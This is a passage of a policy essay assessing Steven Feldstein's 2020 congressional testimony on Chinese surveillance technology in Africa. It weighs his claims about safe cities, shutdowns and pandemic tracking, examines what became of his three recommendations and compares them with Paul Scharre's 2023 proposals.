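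Feldstein's argument is weaker where he contrasts Chinese systems with blunt methods such as shutdowns. A government needs control over a network to shut it down, and Carter and Carter's results suggest that Huawei's technology makes shutdowns more common in autocracies. They also cite research that links shutdowns to traffic-inspecting devices of the kind Huawei installs. Feldstein may therefore have underestimated China's part in repression, even if he was right that cameras mattered little in 2020. The digital rights group Access Now counted 283 shutdowns worldwide in 2023, up from 78 in 2016.

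Feldstein expected safe cities to have more effect over time, and they were already expanding when he testified. In 2015 Museveni received a Chinese system for Kampala with 20 cameras at ten sites, much smaller than the one bought for $126 million in 2019. Kenya signed a $174 million contract with Huawei for smart-city technology that same year.

The Institute of Development Studies' 2026 report covers 11 African countries, including Uganda, Kenya and Zambia. It counted $2 billion in surveillance spending, but the true total is certainly higher, according to Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026). Governments often keep such spending secret, and the researchers found no figures for two of the countries and incomplete accounts for the other nine. Wairagala Wakabi, the report's co-editor, told CIVICUS that governments use the surveillance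 systems to monitor dissent and consolidate state control. Shinn's summary of the report describes a chilling effect on ordinary citizens and journalists.

This is good reason to think that "most likely no" is now out of date in at least some countries. People who believe the police can recognise them may stay away from a protest even if the cameras work badly. But spending and fear do not show how often police use the systems to find and arrest opponents, so it is hard to say whether safe cities now matter as much as shutdowns or spyware.

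### Pandemic surveillance

Fifth, Feldstein claimed that China played only a small part in Africa's pandemic surveillance. He relied on a survey of measures in force on 27 April 2020, less than two weeks before the hearing. Ghana was the only African country with a contact-tracing app. South Africa and Kenya were tracking people through phone data, and Tunisian police were using remote-controlled robots to enforce a quarantine. Older methods were more common, and by his count at least seven countries, including Egypt, Kenya and Uganda, had imprisoned journalists or activists for spreading alleged misinformation. China was mostly sending medical supplies, and Feldstein saw little sign that its tracking methods had reached Africa.

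Commissioner Thea Lee asked whether surveillance introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic might continue after it ended. Feldstein had few African examples, since African countries had been slow to adopt these tools and had so far seen less of the virus. He worried that if Ghana used Chinese technology with built-in surveillance for contact tracing, the technology could be hard to get rid of later.

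Sun saw more enthusiasm for China's approach, citing *The Star*, a South African newspaper that had argued Africa should learn from China's use of phone data to trace infections. This is some evidence of interest, but it does not show that any government had bought a Chinese system. Feldstein's claim was reasonable for the first months of the pandemic, and he warned that the situation could change as cases rose.

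### Cheap phones and ordinary citizens

Ghana is a good example of Feldstein's view that, for an ordinary African, the benefits of Chinese technology roughly offset the harm. Huawei's equipment can cost 30% less than its competitors', and Carter and Carter credit the company with helping to raise internet use in Ghana to 53% of the population by 2022, compared with an African average of 28% in 2019.

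Carter and Carter repeated their main test with Freedom House's ratings of internet freedom. In democracies, internet access and the range of available content improved after Huawei transfers. In autocracies, obstacles to access and violations of users' rights both got worse. Feldstein's rough balance may therefore hold in a democracy such as Ghana, but people in autocracies may face more surveillance and find it harder to get online.

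## The three recommendations to Congress and what became of them

Feldstein ended his testimony by asking Congress for an expert body to propose rules for surveillance technology, a fund for digital rights groups, and a fund to help American companies compete with Chinese ones on price. None of these would stop a Chinese company from selling cameras to an African police force, which fits his view that the technology's effects depend largely on the government that buys it. The Commission adopted none of the three recommendations. Congress has since greatly expanded the agency that would have run the fund for American companies, while the American government has pulled back from the kind of work the first two recommendations called for.

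### An advisory body on surveillance

Feldstein thought there were no settled rules for the responsible use of surveillance technology, so companies and governments made their own. This gave China repeated chances to spread its values on privacy, data sharing and state control of information. He wanted Congress to authorise a high-level commission of policymakers, experts and academics to hold public hearings and agree on recommendations. He said the pandemic made this urgent because governments were introducing new surveillance without working out safeguards or remedies for abuse.

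Feldstein took part of the body's job from an April 2020 article by Rob Berschinski and Benjamin Haas of the advocacy group Human Rights First. They wanted the body to advise on whether the United States had proper procedures for licensing intelligence tools to governments with a pattern of abuse, and whether foreign governments respected human rights when they spied with American help. The body would therefore have examined American exports as well as Chinese ones.

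An advisory panel in Washington cannot bind Huawei or the Ugandan police, and the governments most likely to take its advice are the ones least likely to abuse the technology. This weakness matters more in Africa, where Chinese companies supplied twelve of Feldstein's thirteen countries, than worldwide, where Beraja and colleagues counted nearly as many American surveillance AI deals as Chinese ones. Still, Feldstein's African contacts wanted to know what safeguards Chinese companies were building into their products, and a published standard would have given them something to demand in a contract.

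Governments later wrote rules of this kind without such a body. In March 2023 the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that promotes human rights online, published voluntary principles on government use of surveillance technology. They cover topics close to Feldstein's subject: internet controls, video surveillance combined with AI, and big data analysis. But in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the coalition and dozens of other international bodies.

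In September the United States also gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before (Lee, 2026, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*). The group does not deal with surveillance, but the withdrawal is another sign that the US government has little interest in setting shared rules through international organisations.

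The United States is also a less persuasive example than it was. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Freedom House still rates the American internet as free but that the country's standing has declined substantially over the years. It cites federal authorities' mass surveillance of online activists and the prosecution of journalists who covered protests against immigration enforcement.

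### A digital rights fund

Feldstein's second recommendation was a substantial increase in funding for groups that resist digital repression. The State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights and Labor, where he had worked until 2017, would run a separate fund. It would support local groups, long-term research, and international groups such as Access Now, Privacy International and NetBlocks.

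The international groups were to challenge China's "cyber sovereignty" agenda, the idea that each state may control the internet within its borders. Yun Sun told the same hearing that Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia were among the African countries that wanted to follow it, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's transcript. In Zambia, according to the Commission's Africa chapter, a minister spoke of a "China way" of governing the internet, which included threats to ban Google and Facebook, and the government was preparing a law to jail people for posts it considered harmful to national security. The Media Institute of Southern Africa Zambia and Bloggers of Zambia, local organisations of the sort the fund could have financed, criticised the government's plans.

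Feldstein's testimony contains one good example of public pressure working. South African officials substantially revised a contact-tracing plan after critics attacked its weak privacy protections. But South Africa is a democracy. In Niger, the authorities arrested the journalist Kaka Touda for his reporting on the virus, and a grant would not have prevented that. American money can make things worse for local activists if a government uses it to portray them as foreign agents. Feldstein did not discuss this risk, which is greatest in the countries that most need help.

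Of Feldstein's three proposals, the research money best fits the later evidence about where the harm lies. He wanted to know how far Chinese and Russian companies were helping digital repression to spread, how well their tools silenced dissent, and which methods of resistance worked. He had little data on any of this in 2020. Carter and Carter have since answered part of the first question for Huawei, but they did not test methods of resistance. The largest long-run effect they found was on internet shutdowns. NetBlocks and the Open Observatory of Network Interference, both on Feldstein's list, specialise in detecting shutdowns and blocked websites.

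Congress was already setting aside money for internet freedom programmes, some of it through the same bureau, so only the fund's size and separate status were new. That status would probably not have protected the fund when the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025 and later cancelled many of the bureau's grants, because the bureau would have administered the fund too.

Such work is still needed. According to Hendrix and Jahangir, Freedom House found in 2026 that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the sixteenth year in a row and that only 9.1% of internet users lived in countries it considered free. Iran had imposed the longest nationwide shutdown ever recorded in Freedom House's annual survey. Sixteen years of decline do not show that American funding achieved little, because nobody knows how much worse things would have been without it.

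### Chinese prices and an American fund to match them

Feldstein's third proposal addressed the low prices of Chinese technology. He said that Chinese banks offered loans on condition that the borrower bought technology from Chinese firms, and that the state subsidised those firms with discounted loans, cheap land and electricity, and cash from government investment funds. By one estimate he cited, direct and indirect business subsidies came to more than 3% of China's annual output. That estimate covers all kinds of business, so it does not show how much of the money helps Huawei bid lower in Africa.

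According to the Commission's chapter, Huawei had received $30 billion in loans from the China Development Bank, while ZTE had received $15 billion from the same bank and nearly $4 billion from the Export-Import Bank of China. The Commission concluded that these loans had helped the two companies expand in Africa, where Huawei had built about 70% of the 4G networks.

Feldstein told the Commission that African governments received Chinese bids 40% lower than American or European ones, but he gave no source. The Commission's chapter has a similar figure from Aubrey Hruby of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, who testified later the same day. Hruby had found that Chinese firms won 42% by value of the World Bank's open-bid contracts, often with bids 40% below their competitors'. Those figures cover World Bank projects in general, not surveillance or telecoms specifically.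 Carter and Carter put Huawei equipment at up to 30% cheaper, so Feldstein's number seems somewhat high but not wildly wrong.

The World Bank figure also helps separate his two explanations. Those contracts were open to all bidders, so Chinese firms did not win them through tied loans. When a loan is tied to a particular Chinese company, a Western company cannot win the contract by cutting its price. Scott Morris of the Center for Global Development, another Washington institute, told the Commission that Chinese infrastructure loans were usually made with a particular Chinese company in mind and showed little sign of competitive bidding, even among Chinese firms.

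Feldstein proposed a digital technology infrastructure fund at the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the US agency that finances private investment in developing countries. The fund would offer matching grants or low-interest loans to make American bids cheaper in strategic areas such as 5G networks and smart cities. The DFC could already buy shares in companies, but the fund would add money, give strategic importance much more weight in choosing projects, and use waivers to shorten a slow application process.

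He also said that it was neither practical nor desirable for the United States to compete with China on subsidies. This is hard to reconcile with his proposal, because matching grants and below-market loans are both subsidies. Uganda, for example, signed a $126 million contract with Huawei. If that price was 40% below a hypothetical American bid, the American bid would have been $210 million, and a grant to close the gap would have cost $84 million. An interest-free loan of $210 million, repaid in equal yearly instalments over 20 years, would have cost almost as much, about $79 million at a market interest rate of 5%.

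A small fund for a few important contracts probably would not have started a subsidy race, since China could have ignored it. A fund large enough to win contracts regularly would have given China a reason to cut prices further, which might have benefited African buyers at the expense of American and Chinese taxpayers. Feldstein called his ideas "interim steps", which suggests he had a small fund in mind, but he gave no budget.

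Shinn, Feldstein's fellow witness, told the Commission that the US government was not prepared to pay for head-to-head competition with China in Africa, and that private companies had not filled the gap. Yet he too asked Congress for more money for the US Export-Import Bank, and he wanted the DFC to reserve a significant share of its funding for Africa. Feldstein's fund set no share aside for Africa, so all of its money could have gone elsewhere.

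The fund would also have had few complete 5G networks to support, because it was meant for American bids and the main Western rivals to Huawei and ZTE are Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. In smart cities, it could have done harm. Feldstein had just explained how police could misuse these systems, but he attached no human rights conditions to the money, and he wanted strategic considerations to count for more and paperwork for less. Without such conditions, the United States could have ended up paying for an American camera network in a country that would use it much as it would have used one from Huawei. His advisory body might have supplied the missing rules, which is a good reason to have set it up first.

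The DFC got more money to work with, but not the kind of digital fund Feldstein described. In December 2025 Congress renewed the agency's authority and raised the ceiling on its commitments from $60 billion to $205 billion. But Bureaucracy Times' *Congress More Than Tripled the Credit Limit of an Agency* (2026) reports that the agency's new commitments fell by 70% and that it disclosed less to the public. Bureaucracy Times is a small news site, so the figure deserves some caution. If it is right, a shortage of lending authority was not holding the DFC back, and Feldstein's complaint about slow procedures may have been more important than his request for more funds.

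Other programmes come closer to what he wanted. In December 2019, five months before he testified, Congress had told the Export-Import Bank to offer terms that could compete with China's in fields including wireless equipment and AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology, from chips and data centres to models and applications, backed by federal loans, guarantees and investment. Feldstein also wanted to help American companies compete, but he aimed to limit repression, while the stated purpose of Trump's programme is to extend American leadership in AI and reduce dependence on rivals' technology.

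### What the Commission recommended instead

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's Recommendations* (2020) has 19 items. The sixth is the closest to Feldstein's advisory body. It asked Congress to hold hearings on a proposed committee to coordinate American policy on international technical standards. The committee's members would have been senior political appointees rather than outside experts, and they would have set priorities based on the effect on national security and economic competitiveness.

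The third item would have let the Federal Trade Commission block company mergers that foreign subsidies had made possible. That might have protected American companies from subsidised buyers, but it would not have affected the price of a network in Lusaka. No item proposed a digital rights fund or a technology fund at the DFC.

The commissioners did use Feldstein as a source of facts. They drew on him for the passages on surveillance, and an interview with him and his 2019 Carnegie paper were among the sources for a map of China's partnerships in Africa, which marks the countries that use Chinese technology for digital surveillance. In the chapter's section on the Digital Silk Road, they cited him for the ZTE chief executive's boast about building Ethiopia's whole national network, and used it to warn that Chinese companies could set Africa's standards for new technologies such as 5G. Feldstein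 had followed the quotation with a warning against holding China responsible for Ethiopia's digital repression, but the commissioners did not repeat that warning.

### Paul Scharre's proposals in 2023

On 4 May 2023, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, testified to the Commission. His testimony, *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism* (Scharre, 2023), was more pessimistic than Feldstein's. He said that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology, but he was even more troubled by the spread of Chinese-style laws and norms. China had held training sessions on internet policy with more than thirty countries. Zimbabwe, whose officials had attended Chinese seminars, adopted a cybersecurity law in 2021 that Scharre described as modelled on China's.

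Scharre made four recommendations:

- Congress should pass a national data privacy law and require companies to label AI-generated content.
- It should give the executive branch power to act against foreign ownership of important communications technology, with TikTok as his main example.
- It should give the National Institute of Standards and Technology more money to take part in setting international standards.
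- The State and Commerce Departments should bring the leading technology democracies together in a new group to agree on shared rules.

Concern about technical standards usefully extends Feldstein's argument about norms. In 2019, leaked documents from a United Nations telecoms agency showed delegates considering draft rules for facial recognition that included storing a person's race in a database. A government that bought equipment built to such a standard would get a tool for racial profiling even if it hadn't asked for one.

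Feldstein and Scharre both wanted democracies to agree on rules, but Scharre thought the work had to begin with American law. He proposed no money for activists or for cheaper networks abroad. His four recommendations would not have changed the prices facing an African minister choosing between Huawei and a more expensive supplier, whereas Feldstein's DFC fund, despite its faults, would have.

Neither man asked for new export controls or sanctions, both of which the United States was already using. In 2019 the Commerce Department had restricted American sales to Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua and SenseTime, all of which Feldstein named as suppliers of surveillance technology. The Commission went further. Under the fourth item on its 2020 list, when a Chinese entity was sanctioned for human rights violations, its parent company would have been sanctioned too. Feldstein did not explain why he left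 these tools out, but his account of Zimbabwe, where American sanctions had left the business to Chinese companies, suggests one reason to doubt them.
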